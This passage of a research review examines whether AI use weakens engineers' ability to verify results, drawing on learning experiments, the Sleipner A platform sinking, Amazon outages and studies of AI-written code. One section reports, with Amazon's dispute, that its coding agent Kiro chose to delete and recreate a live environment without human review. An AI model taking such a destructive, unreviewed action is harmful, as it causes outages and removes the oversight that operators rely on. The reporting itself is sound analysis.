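| AI allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

Students who learned with AI did much better than other students if they could also use it in the exam. Without it, they did about as well, though the interval includes both a moderate average benefit and a moderate average harm, and the individual results varied widely. The researchers finished their search in December 2025, so they did not include the Trio experiment.

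The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. The Middlebury students needed to learn facts and concepts, and those with AI spent more of their time reading and searching and less writing. In the Trio experiment, participants practiced by writing and repairing code, which the AI could do for them. If this is right, AI may help an engineering student learn what shear force is but hinder them from learning to calculate it. The Middlebury result does not fully fit this explanation, because the AI group also wrote somewhat better essays a week later without AI.

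How people use AI probably matters too. Of the Middlebury students who used it, 61 percent worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9 percent had it do the work for them. The students who had AI do the work handed in highly rated essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. There were only a handful of these students, and they chose this approach themselves.

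Experiments that steer people toward a particular way of using AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of them. In four, learners scored higher on later tests if the researchers had steered them toward doing more of the thinking, with gains from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear benefit. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the four, in high school mathematics classes in Turkey. Students who had used an AI tutor that gave hints did better on later tests than students who had ordinary access to GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, ordinary access had made students worse at working alone, and the tutor removed only part of that harm. A comparison between two ways of using AI can therefore favour one of them even if students would have learned more without AI.

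People who already know the subject may also learn more from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, possibly because senior lawyers can recognise what is good about a draft and remember it. The Trio experiment does not support this idea, because even programmers with seven or more years of experience scored lower on average if they had used AI.

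### Losing a skill that people already had

These experiments provide evidence about whether people fail to acquire skill when they use AI. None of the participants in the Trio experiment had used Trio before, so they had no skill with it to lose. To show deskilling, researchers need to test people before they start using AI and again later, and compare them with people who don't use it, because performance can change for other reasons. For engineers, this could mean testing hand calculation before a firm introduces AI and again a year later, and giving the same tests to similar engineers who do not use AI.

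The second fraction experiment began with a test. People who mainly asked the AI for answers did 11 percentage points worse on the final problems than on that test, while people without AI did 1 point better. Missed practice or lower motivation is more likely to explain the drop than deskilling, because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The final problems were also harder on the whole, and the people without AI had just practised similar ones.

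The most direct measurement of deskilling here comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

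*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational: the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, and they had no comparison group of doctors who went without it. Differences between the patients or the seasons could therefore explain some of the fall. The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Doctors are therefore unlikely to have saved the AI for difficult patients, but the patients seen before and after AI was introduced may still have differed.

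The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. The larger fall could also be a statistical effect, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next, with or without AI.

Even if AI caused the fall in detection rates, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. A doctor who recognises adenomas as well as ever will find fewer of them after getting used to searching less carefully, which would be closer to complacency than to deskilling. Detection rates alone cannot distinguish the two, but a researcher could do so by also showing the doctors still images and asking whether each contains an adenoma.

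The same kind of AI may help doctors who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality. With so few doctors, the difference could come from individual talent. But it is plausible that trainees learn from such a tool, since it shows them where to look while they carry out the examination themselves.

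## Accident and outage reports: the Sleipner A platform and Amazon's outages

In August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger after its designers relied on a computer analysis that was badly wrong. The loss was about $700 million. The software contained no AI, but like engineers who use AI, the designers had far more computer results than they could check by hand and had to decide which ones to check.

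### How Sleipner A sank

The base was a Condeep, a hollow concrete structure that floats during construction and later stands on the seabed. To fit the deck, a crew pumps water into the base until it is almost submerged, floats the deck over it and pumps the water out, so that the base rises and lifts the deck. Water presses hardest on the walls during this operation, because the base is about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service. Designers cannot simply thicken the walls, because the base has to float, so they accept small safety margins.

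*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a base 110 metres high with 24 cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. The small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, which pushed outwards on their walls.

On 23 August, a crew was lowering the base to prepare for the deck and had about 5 metres to go when a tricell wall broke. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a Norwegian industrial history page, almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could handle. The base sank about 18 minutes later, but all 22 people on board had escaped unhurt.

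### Two errors that made the wall look safe

Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, investigated the sinking. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reports the main finding, that the designers' finite element analysis of the whole structure, with 23,000 elements, gave shear forces only 53 percent of the correct values in the area that failed. This is an understatement of 47 percent, though later accounts put it at 43 or 45 percent.

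Shear force tends to make one part of a wall slide past the part next to it. Concrete resists it poorly, so designers often add stirrups, steel bars that run through the thickness of the wall. The stirrups in this wall stopped just below the place where it broke, because the designers had calculated that the concrete above needed none.

The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could resist. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which gave too much credit to the way compression along a wall helps it resist shear. After the accident, the firm responsible for the structural design hired Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, to work out why the wall had failed. Their own method, which they had developed from laboratory tests on concrete, came much closer than the code:

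| Depth of water | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Depth at which Collins and Vecchio's analysis predicted failure |
| About 65 m | Depth at which the wall failed |
| 70 m | Depth the wall had to withstand |
| 105 m | Depth it had to withstand with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Depth at which the code formula predicted failure |

The steel in the corners of the tricells was also too short. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the designers had either extended the stirrups upwards or made the corner bars about half a metre longer. Either change would probably have saved the base that day, but the wall still could not have withstood 105 metres of water.

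### A check that takes one line

An engineer could have found the error in the shear force without a computer. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use simulation, shows how by modelling the wall as a 5-metre beam supported at both ends.

Consider a strip of the wall one metre high. Water pushes evenly along its whole length, so the total force is the pressure *p* multiplied by the length *L*. The strip is symmetrical, so each end carries half of this force:

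V = pL ÷ 2

For a wall 5 metres long, the shear force *V* at each end is therefore 2.5 times the pressure. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 640 kilonewtons per square metre:

V = 640 × 5 ÷ 2 = 1,600 kilonewtons per metre of height

An analysis that understated this by 45 percent would have given about 880. Even a rough estimate would have exposed such a large difference. An engineer who misjudged the length as 4 metres would still have expected 1,280.

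The shear force is unusually easy to calculate because it depends only on the load and the symmetry of the wall. The bending moment and the compression also depend on how stiff the wall is compared with the corners that hold it. NAFEMS found that a hand calculation overestimated the bending moment by about 14 percent and underestimated the compression by about 10 percent. It considered both estimates, and the one for the shear force, good enough for designing the wall.

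Even knowing the correct shear force might not have saved the platform. By the code formula, which was wrong, the wall would have failed at 120 metres, about 1.7 times the 70 metres it had to withstand. An engineer who used that formula with the correct force could have concluded that the wall met the required factor of 1.5. Statoil's investigators also thought that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. But with the correct force, the designers would have known that the computer analysis was unreliable and that this wall was much closer to its limit than it had appeared.

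The hand calculation also doesn't explain why the computer was wrong. To find out why, an engineer has to know how finite element programs calculate stresses. The computers of the time could not handle small elements throughout such a large structure, so the designers used large ones, some distorted to fit the corners. The program calculated stresses at particular points inside each element, and the designers had to use these to find the force at the end of the wall. NAFEMS showed that this works well for rectangular elements, but with distorted elements like Sleipner's, the calculated force was wrong by about 48 percent even at the point inside the element, and by about 62 percent when taken as the force at the end of the wall.

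An engineer could therefore detect the error with basic statics alone, but needed specialist knowledge of the software's methods to diagnose it. Investigators had the analysis redone with different software, and the contractor confirmed the cause with full-scale tests on eight sections of the structure.

### Why the designers did not check that wall

The designers checked some results by hand. They had used software to analyze several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and list the most critical ones to check. The ends of the tricell walls were not on the list because the same software had understated the force on them and overstated their strength, so even careful checks of every listed location would not have exposed the error.

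An engineer who lets an AI tool point out the riskiest parts of its own work could have the same problem. To avoid it, the engineer has to use their understanding of the structure to choose some of the checks, for example by asking where water pressure creates the largest shear forces.

Most of what is publicly known about the design work comes from *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which draws on interviews with project engineers and the companies' internal reports. Wackers found that reviewers had come close to identifying the cause of the error. In October 1988, the firm preparing the detailed drawings raised the issue of distorted elements in the tricells and elsewhere. Another company, Veritec, warned that long, narrow elements could make the results inaccurate.

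Two consultants then reviewed every distorted element. A software handbook advised that angles could generally deviate by up to 45 degrees, and those in the tricells deviated by 13 and 26 degrees. Designers had also used similar elements in the domes of an earlier platform. The consultants recommended changes in several places, including the domes, but the team decided that the distortion in the tricells did not matter and left it unchanged.

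They were discussing whether the model was acceptable, but they could have tested its answer. The calculation from NAFEMS can determine how much shear force a particular wall carries, which a rule about angles cannot do, and even someone with no opinion about the elements can use it.

Formal quality assurance did not help either. Statoil wanted to spend fewer hours on its own design reviews and made the contractor, Norwegian Contractors, responsible for setting up procedures. The contractor based its manual on national standards that did not suit this type of engineering very well. Statoil audited and approved the procedures. Veritec reviewed only the documents that Statoil selected, and many results went straight from one computer program to the next without appearing in a printed report. Statoil's investigators later criticised the lack of independent evaluation of the results.

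### What the designers knew

Sleipner A was the twelfth Condeep that Norwegian Contractors built. It was the first for which the company did the main computer analysis itself, but its engineers had already done ten large studies of this kind. The firm that turned the results into drawings had worked on every earlier Condeep. Wackers rejects the explanation that the contractor gave the job to its weaker engineers, and describes the team as part of one of Norway's leading groups of offshore concrete experts.

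Engineers with this background would have known how to calculate the shear force at the end of a beam. The case therefore shows what can happen when people do not use their knowledge, but it is weak evidence about people who lack it. It also shows that experienced engineers with formal review procedures can miss an error that a short calculation would reveal.

The code formula, by contrast, was the accepted method among experienced engineers, and Collins and colleagues noted that the American code still contained the same provisions when they wrote. A designer with excellent foundational skill could have applied the formula correctly and still got the wrong strength, because the error was in the field's accepted knowledge and only better experiments could correct it.

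Engineers disagree about how obvious the error in the analysis was. A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results could not be right. Wackers replies that the error is easy to see only for people who already know that the wall broke. One of the contractor's senior engineers recognised the danger in the tricell corners when investigators showed him the design, but by then he was looking for a reason the platform had sunk. Similarly, in the Berlin simulator experiments, students who had seen the diagnostic aid fail were more likely to use what they knew.

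Wackers goes further and argues that the designers made no error, because they followed the standards of the time and used sound engineering judgement. That is hard to accept when the calculated shear force was about half the true value. Wackers says he is not an engineer, and one of his sources was a report the design team wrote in response to accusations during the liability dispute. But his account explains how capable people could make a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

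Some of the contractor's knowledge about tricells also seems to have been in its earlier designs more than in its engineers' heads. In the 1970s, the corners of the tricells cracked on another platform, Statfjord A, and the company responded by changing their shape and adding bent steel bars. A later series of platforms had tricells that were closed at the top, so crews could control the water pressure inside. Sleipner A's tricells had an open hole instead, and the designers replaced the bent bars with straight ones. None of the engineers Wackers interviewed could give the main reason for the hole, and several did not remember it. An engineer who doesn't know why an earlier design has a feature may remove it without realising what it prevents.

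### The same error on another platform

The contractor had made the same error in the base of Draugen, a platform it was building for Shell. Shell's manager for the base, Sigbjørn Egeland, told Draugen Industriminne that he had previously felt "boundless confidence" in the contractor. Shell stopped work on the base and commissioned its own analyses from inside and outside the company. After about three months, the analyses agreed with the contractor's tests, and construction resumed. From then on, Shell had independent experts test all the important conclusions.

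Shell's checks were useful because other people carried them out and had a specific reason to doubt the design. A second team using the same software and assumptions could have confirmed the wrong answer, much as the student at Georgia Tech made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Statoil needed a new base for Sleipner quickly, since the delay might cost $1 million a day in lost gas production. Correcting the software would take too long, so engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the first Condeep platforms twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had finished the design and the builders had completed most of the structure. The new base was joined to its deck on 29 April 1993.

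Collins and colleagues concluded that engineers can and always should obtain most of the important design values by fairly simple hand calculations, however complex the structure. Ivar (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, called for more teaching emphasis on basic structural mechanics and for automatic warnings in commercial software. The recovery also depended on people who could still use the older methods. A firm whose engineers had only designed with software would probably have had to wait for the corrected programs or hire someone else.

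### Amazon's December 2025 interruption

Amazon's recent outages are more relevant to AI, but much less about them is public, and the company disputes much of what journalists have reported. In February 2026, the Financial Times described an interruption to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies. According to a summary by the technology news site GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said a system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention.

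Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," not AI. It said that someone using any other tool, or working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In one of 39 regions, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

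The Financial Times reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false," and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two explanations of the December interruption are partly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action after an engineer has given it too much access. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that Amazon's reply blamed its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI. Quinn is a consultant who helps customers reduce their AWS bills, and his article is commentary, not an independent investigation.

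If the newspaper's account is right, nobody reviewed the agent's decision before it took effect, so the incident isn't evidence of whether an engineer could have recognised the decision as a mistake. The engineers instead needed to know beforehand what the agent might do with the access they gave it.

### Amazon's March 2026 outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week. One lasted six hours, during which shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts the losses from another outage, on 2 March, at about 120,000 orders.

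The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon staff prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the later one no longer included that reference. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the website's infrastructure, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the website.

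The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which also relied on the Financial Times, reported that one of the new measures would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that it did not require such approval.

In a public statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon said the underlying problem was that its systems let one team's mistake affect too much. It also described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

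The two sides may disagree partly because they describe the changes differently. The Safety Mag reported that Amazon required additional approvals and documentation for critical systems for 90 days. If those rules applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, they would not contradict Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI. "AI-assisted" could also cover an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then writes the code, which "AI-written" would not. Neither point explains why the reference to AI disappeared from the document, and no independent investigator has published an account of the outages.

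### What the Amazon engineer needed to know

Of these incidents, the one with the wiki is the closest to ordinary checking, since a person received wrong advice and acted on it. To detect the error, the engineer had to know how Amazon's system worked at the time, or at least suspect that the documentation was out of date. A computer science degree would not have taught them how the system worked. A less skilled programmer who had worked on the latest version might have rejected advice that a highly skilled new hire would have followed.

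The engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly, but a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and an AI tool may leave that date out of its summary. Foundational skill could still prompt an engineer to ask where the advice came from, test it on a small part of the system and prepare a way to undo the change. Amazon did not say whether this engineer did any of this or how experienced the engineer was.

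The reported approval rule, whether or not Amazon adopted it, depends on senior engineers catching errors that junior ones miss. The evidence that they do is mixed. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programming experience did not predict how well participants judged AI-written assertions, although nearly all of them could already program reasonably well. Senior engineers probably know more about how a company's systems fit together, which would have been useful in the wiki incident, but their time is limited. Quinn points out that peer review needs people, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

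None of the published accounts of the Amazon outages or the Moonwell loss establishes that an engineer lacked the necessary knowledge. The retaining walls described by CROSS are clearer evidence of missing knowledge because the designer had no relevant qualification. But one case cannot show how often unqualified designers notice such errors.

### Why accident reports cannot give a hit rate

Accident investigators usually learn only about the errors that people missed. Suppose that over ten years, reviewers at one engineering firm caught 9 out of 10 dangerous errors, and reviewers at another caught 999 out of 1,000. If each firm had one collapse, their accident records would be the same.

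The eleven Condeeps before Sleipner A do not solve this problem. Their designers may have made few errors, caught the ones they made, or left enough spare strength for the errors not to matter. The error in Draugen's base became known before it caused damage only because another platform had sunk.

Accident reports can also give a misleading impression of experts. Companies hire experienced engineers to design offshore platforms, so nearly every platform failure will involve experienced engineers, even if novices would be ten times as likely to miss the same errors. To compare the two groups, researchers would need to know how much similar work each had checked.

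Investigators' aims and interests affect what they look for. After Sleipner A sank, Statoil and the contractor wanted to find a specific fault they could correct, so that they could reuse most of the design. Lawyers then focused the claim for damages on the contractor and exempted its subcontractors. Technical reports remained confidential until the parties settled in 1997. There was no public inquiry, because nobody had died and the sinking had not damaged the environment. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a reason to play down their part in an outage, while the anonymous employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have had reasons to emphasise it.

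Companies could collect better evidence than they publish. Amazon says it uses a process called Correction of Error to review every incident, even those customers did not notice. A review that starts with an incident leaves out errors that a colleague caught before they caused one. If companies also recorded those errors, along with who found them and how, they could estimate how many their reviewers catch, though they would still have to allow for errors nobody has found yet.

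## Repository records and surveys of practising engineers

Software projects record ordinary work as well as failures. A repository stores a project's code, and each change saved to it is called a commit. Developers often submit commits in a pull request, which a colleague can review before merging it into the project. Researchers can use these records to count faults that never caused an outage and to see who reviewed each change. Other researchers have surveyed engineers about how they check code.

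### Faults that remain in AI-written code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign that one of five AI tools had helped write it, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. The researchers ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on the files before and after each change. They attributed an issue to a commit if the issue appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed.

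They found 484,366 issues. About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one, and those commits introduced an average of 17.5 each.

| Type of issue | Example | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to maintain | A variable that the program never uses | 89.3% |
| Incorrect | A reference to a variable that does not exist | 6.0% |
| Insecure | A file path built from unchecked input | 4.7% |

AI-assisted commits also removed issues. They removed slightly more maintenance issues than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

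The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project, and 22.7 percent of those they could track were still there. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. In another, a reference to a variable that did not exist lasted 42 days. Liu and colleagues grouped the issues by age but did not calculate how long an issue typically lasts.

| Time since the commit | Issues still present |
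|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

In the table, older issues are no less likely to remain than newer ones, although they should be if developers kept removing issues at a steady rate. Perhaps developers remove most of the issues they care about within weeks and leave the rest. But the older issues may come from different projects and earlier versions of the tools, so the groups may not be comparable.

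These figures do not show that AI writes worse code than people do. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written commits, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Developers may also have noticed some of the issues that remain, such as an unused variable, and not cared. Some issues disappeared only because somebody deleted the file. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, they found that 14 were false alarms.

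Static analysis finds only errors with a recognisable pattern. It would probably have missed Moonwell's pricing error, because code that leaves out a multiplication is still valid code. But developers can run these tools with little knowledge of the subject, so lack of foundational skill is a poor explanation for most of the issues that remained. More likely, nobody ran the tools or nobody acted on the warnings.

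### Who reviews the extra code

If AI helps less experienced people write more code, the people who know a project best may have to spend more time checking it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in Microsoft's open-source projects, which also accept code from outsiders. It compared the year before GitHub's June 2021 preview of its AI assistant Copilot with the year after. The preview officially supported only five programming languages, so projects in other languages served as the comparison group.

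The researchers defined core contributors as the quarter who had made the most commits before the release. After the release, core contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more code but made 19 percent fewer commits of their own. Less active contributors made more commits, with a 43.5 percent increase among the least active. Pull requests also needed 2.4 percent more rework.

Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, and the preview was far less capable than today's tools. Some of the change in commits may also be statistical, as with the Polish colonoscopy centres, because unusually busy people tend to be less busy the next year and the least busy tend to become busier. The researchers' formula for individual contributors does not separately adjust for this. This effect is less likely to explain the increase in reviewing, because we would expect the busiest people to review less too.

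*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers estimated that developers' own use of AI had multiplied their output by about 1.5, but they could not tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

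Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The record can't show whether reviewers who approved a change without comment had read it carefully, just as the Berlin simulator logs couldn't show whether students took in the readings they opened. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, which left less time for each one.

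The company's reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as the rest. However, Bodkin and colleagues found that in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. Reviewers there also left fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent for the others. The drop in both groups suggests that reviewers were short of time, regardless of their views on AI.

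### Why a revert rate can hide undetected errors

The developers whom He and colleagues followed did not revert a larger share of changes, even with less human review. Reverting a change removes it from the project and restores the earlier code. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of about 1.8. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that revert rates miss defects.

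Developers revert an error only after somebody has detected it. They also have to trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a correction. Leaving aside reverts made for other reasons, the rate depends on three quantities:

revert rate = error rate × share of errors detected × share of detected errors reverted

The following invented numbers describe a company that doubles its output while its error rate doubles and its developers become half as likely to detect each error. Developers revert half of the errors they detect.

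| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with an error | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Errors detected | 30 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Errors reverted | 15 | 30 |
| Revert rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Undetected errors | 20 | 140 |

The revert rate stays the same while the number of undetected errors rises sevenfold. An improvement could also leave the rate unchanged. If only 3 percent of changes contained an error and developers detected every one, they would still revert 1.5 percent of changes.

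This makes the revert rate particularly unsuitable for judging whether engineers need foundational skill. If a company replaced its developers with less knowledgeable ones, the new developers might notice fewer errors and so revert fewer changes, which would make the code appear to have improved.

He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes, which cover errors that developers correct without reverting a change. The number of bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with about 1.8 times for all pull requests per developer. The researchers could not tell whether AI had introduced more bugs or developers finally had time to repair old ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers could not see whether a fix involved the same files, and some errors take much longer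 than two weeks to become noticeable.

None of these rates is weighted by severity, so a reverted spelling mistake counts as much as a reverted pricing error like Moonwell's.

### How people with different experience say they check code

Surveys can ask engineers about checking that leaves no record, but few have done so. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI coding tools and found that only four covered quality assurance.

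Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who do vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language, letting AI write it and judging it mainly by running it. The sample had 54 people from each of three groups: people with no programming training, novices and professional developers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

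| Statement, shortened | No training (median) | Novices (median) | Professionals (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

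The groups did not differ significantly on the first two statements. People without training were about as aware of hidden problems as professionals were, and about as likely to say they checked carefully. They may have meant something different by "carefully", since someone who can't read code might run a program once, see it work and consider that a careful test.

The groups differed more in what they did after finding an error. Those without training were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging, and more likely than both other groups to give up because they could not understand the code. This fits the argument that diagnosis depends more on knowledge than detection does. Professionals also reported checking AI-written code more often. About 45 percent said they always checked it before using it, and only the group without training included people who said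 they never did.

Fawzy and colleagues then controlled for how many hours a week people coded without AI, how many hours they vibe coded and how long they had been vibe coding. With these controls, a person's group no longer predicted how they checked or debugged. People who coded more without AI checked more often and were less likely to ask the AI again instead of debugging.

People who already program well are more likely to code without AI. About half of the professionals did so for at least 11 hours a week, while 46 percent of people without training never did. Because experience and practice overlap this much, it is hard to tell from a survey of 162 people whether regular practice without AI keeps people able to check its work. None of the measures clearly predicted who gave up on debugging.

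### Asking the model to repair its own mistakes

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 practitioners and 3 researchers who regularly use AI to write code. The practitioners had between 4 and 25 years of work experience. All 20 participants combined several kinds of checks, most often reading the code and running tests. Nineteen said that AI produces subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

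When they found a fault, they most commonly described it to the AI and asked for a correction, repeating this until they were satisfied. Sixteen had at some point given up on an AI solution because they could not make it work. They may still have been able to write a working solution themselves. An experienced developer may ask the AI again because it is quicker than editing the code, and may give up on its solution to write a better one.

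The researchers also examined 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, choosing ones in which the model appeared to apologise for a mistake. In one, a developer wanted a program to restore the marks that show which part of a word to stress. ChatGPT's code treated each mark as punctuation and separated it from its word, so later steps could not put it back correctly. ChatGPT repeatedly adjusted the spacing, punctuation and word matching, but never changed the step that separated the marks. A developer who understood the cause could have told it to keep each mark attached to its word, but one who could only report that the output was still wrong might have continued indefinitely.

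The third source, a search for commits in which developers blamed AI for a fault they were fixing, found 230 genuine cases. The commit messages occasionally show how a person diagnosed an error. One developer reported fixing bugs introduced by Copilot "and my poor review skills." The developer had thought Copilot was passing the wrong type of data to a function, but it was calling the wrong function. Both functions existed, so a check for references to missing code would not have caught the mistake.

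Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases in the conversations where the AI had chosen a fundamentally wrong approach, but only 7 in the commits. They suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. If so, developers catch many serious errors before committing the code, and a study of commits alone misses these successes. But the conversations can't be used to estimate the share of errors that developers catch either, because the researchers selected ones in which somebody had probably already noticed a mistake.

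### Engineers and students who doubt their own ability to check

In a survey that Anthropic published in December 2025, some of its engineers said they feared losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. They were describing deskilling, since they already had these skills. Their concern deserves attention because they use the tool heavily and work for the company that sells it, but their reports don't measure whether their skills have declined.

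Students may never acquire the skill at all. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Undergraduate Electrical and Computer Engineering Education* (El Helbawy and Bogatin, 2026) reports a survey of 178 students in electrical and computer engineering and related courses at the University of Colorado Boulder. About 91 percent had used ChatGPT for a course at least rarely.

| Statement, shortened | Students who agreed |
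|---|---|
| I critically evaluate ChatGPT's responses | 86.4% |
| I verify its answers using other resources | 72.7% |
| I sometimes struggle to tell whether its responses are correct | 39.2% |
| I sometimes rely on it without fully understanding the solution | 25.6% |

The first and third figures add up to well over 100 percent, so at least about a quarter of the students must have agreed both that they evaluated ChatGPT's answers critically and that they sometimes could not tell whether the answers were right. Both can be true, since a student can examine a circuit calculation closely and still lack the knowledge to judge it.

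The survey did not test whether the students could recognise wrong answers, so those who admitted to struggling may not have been the worst at it. The Dunning-Kruger effect would suggest that a student who knows little may see no reason to doubt an answer. In the Duke experiment, students who were more confident about detecting errors tended, if anything, to do worse.

### Job titles and activity are poor measures of knowledge

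None of these studies directly measured how well people knew the subject they were checking. Liu and colleagues recorded nothing about the developers' knowledge. Xu and colleagues used the number of earlier commits as a sign of experience, while He and colleagues had job titles. A senior developer with thousands of commits may still know little about how a loan should work or how much load a beam can carry.

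Fawzy and colleagues asked participants to classify themselves by describing their programming background. Of the 96 participants who had answered the same question about four weeks earlier, 25 gave a different answer the second time. Most of the 25 moved towards the novice group, and only one moved between the untrained and professional groups.

A company could get better evidence by testing its developers' knowledge, as the calculator researchers tested numeracy, and then recording which faults each developer missed in review. Some faults would never be found, so it could also plant known errors in some pull requests, with the developers' consent, and before the code went live, remove any that reviewers had missed. It could then compare hit rates and false-alarm rates across levels of knowledge, during normal work and under normal time pressure.

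## Trials of teaching engineers to recognise wrong results

James Hanson, a civil engineering professor at Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in the United States, has tested whether a classroom course can teach students to recognise wrong results without years of work experience. Before designing the course, he asked practising engineers how they spotted them.

### How structural engineers found errors

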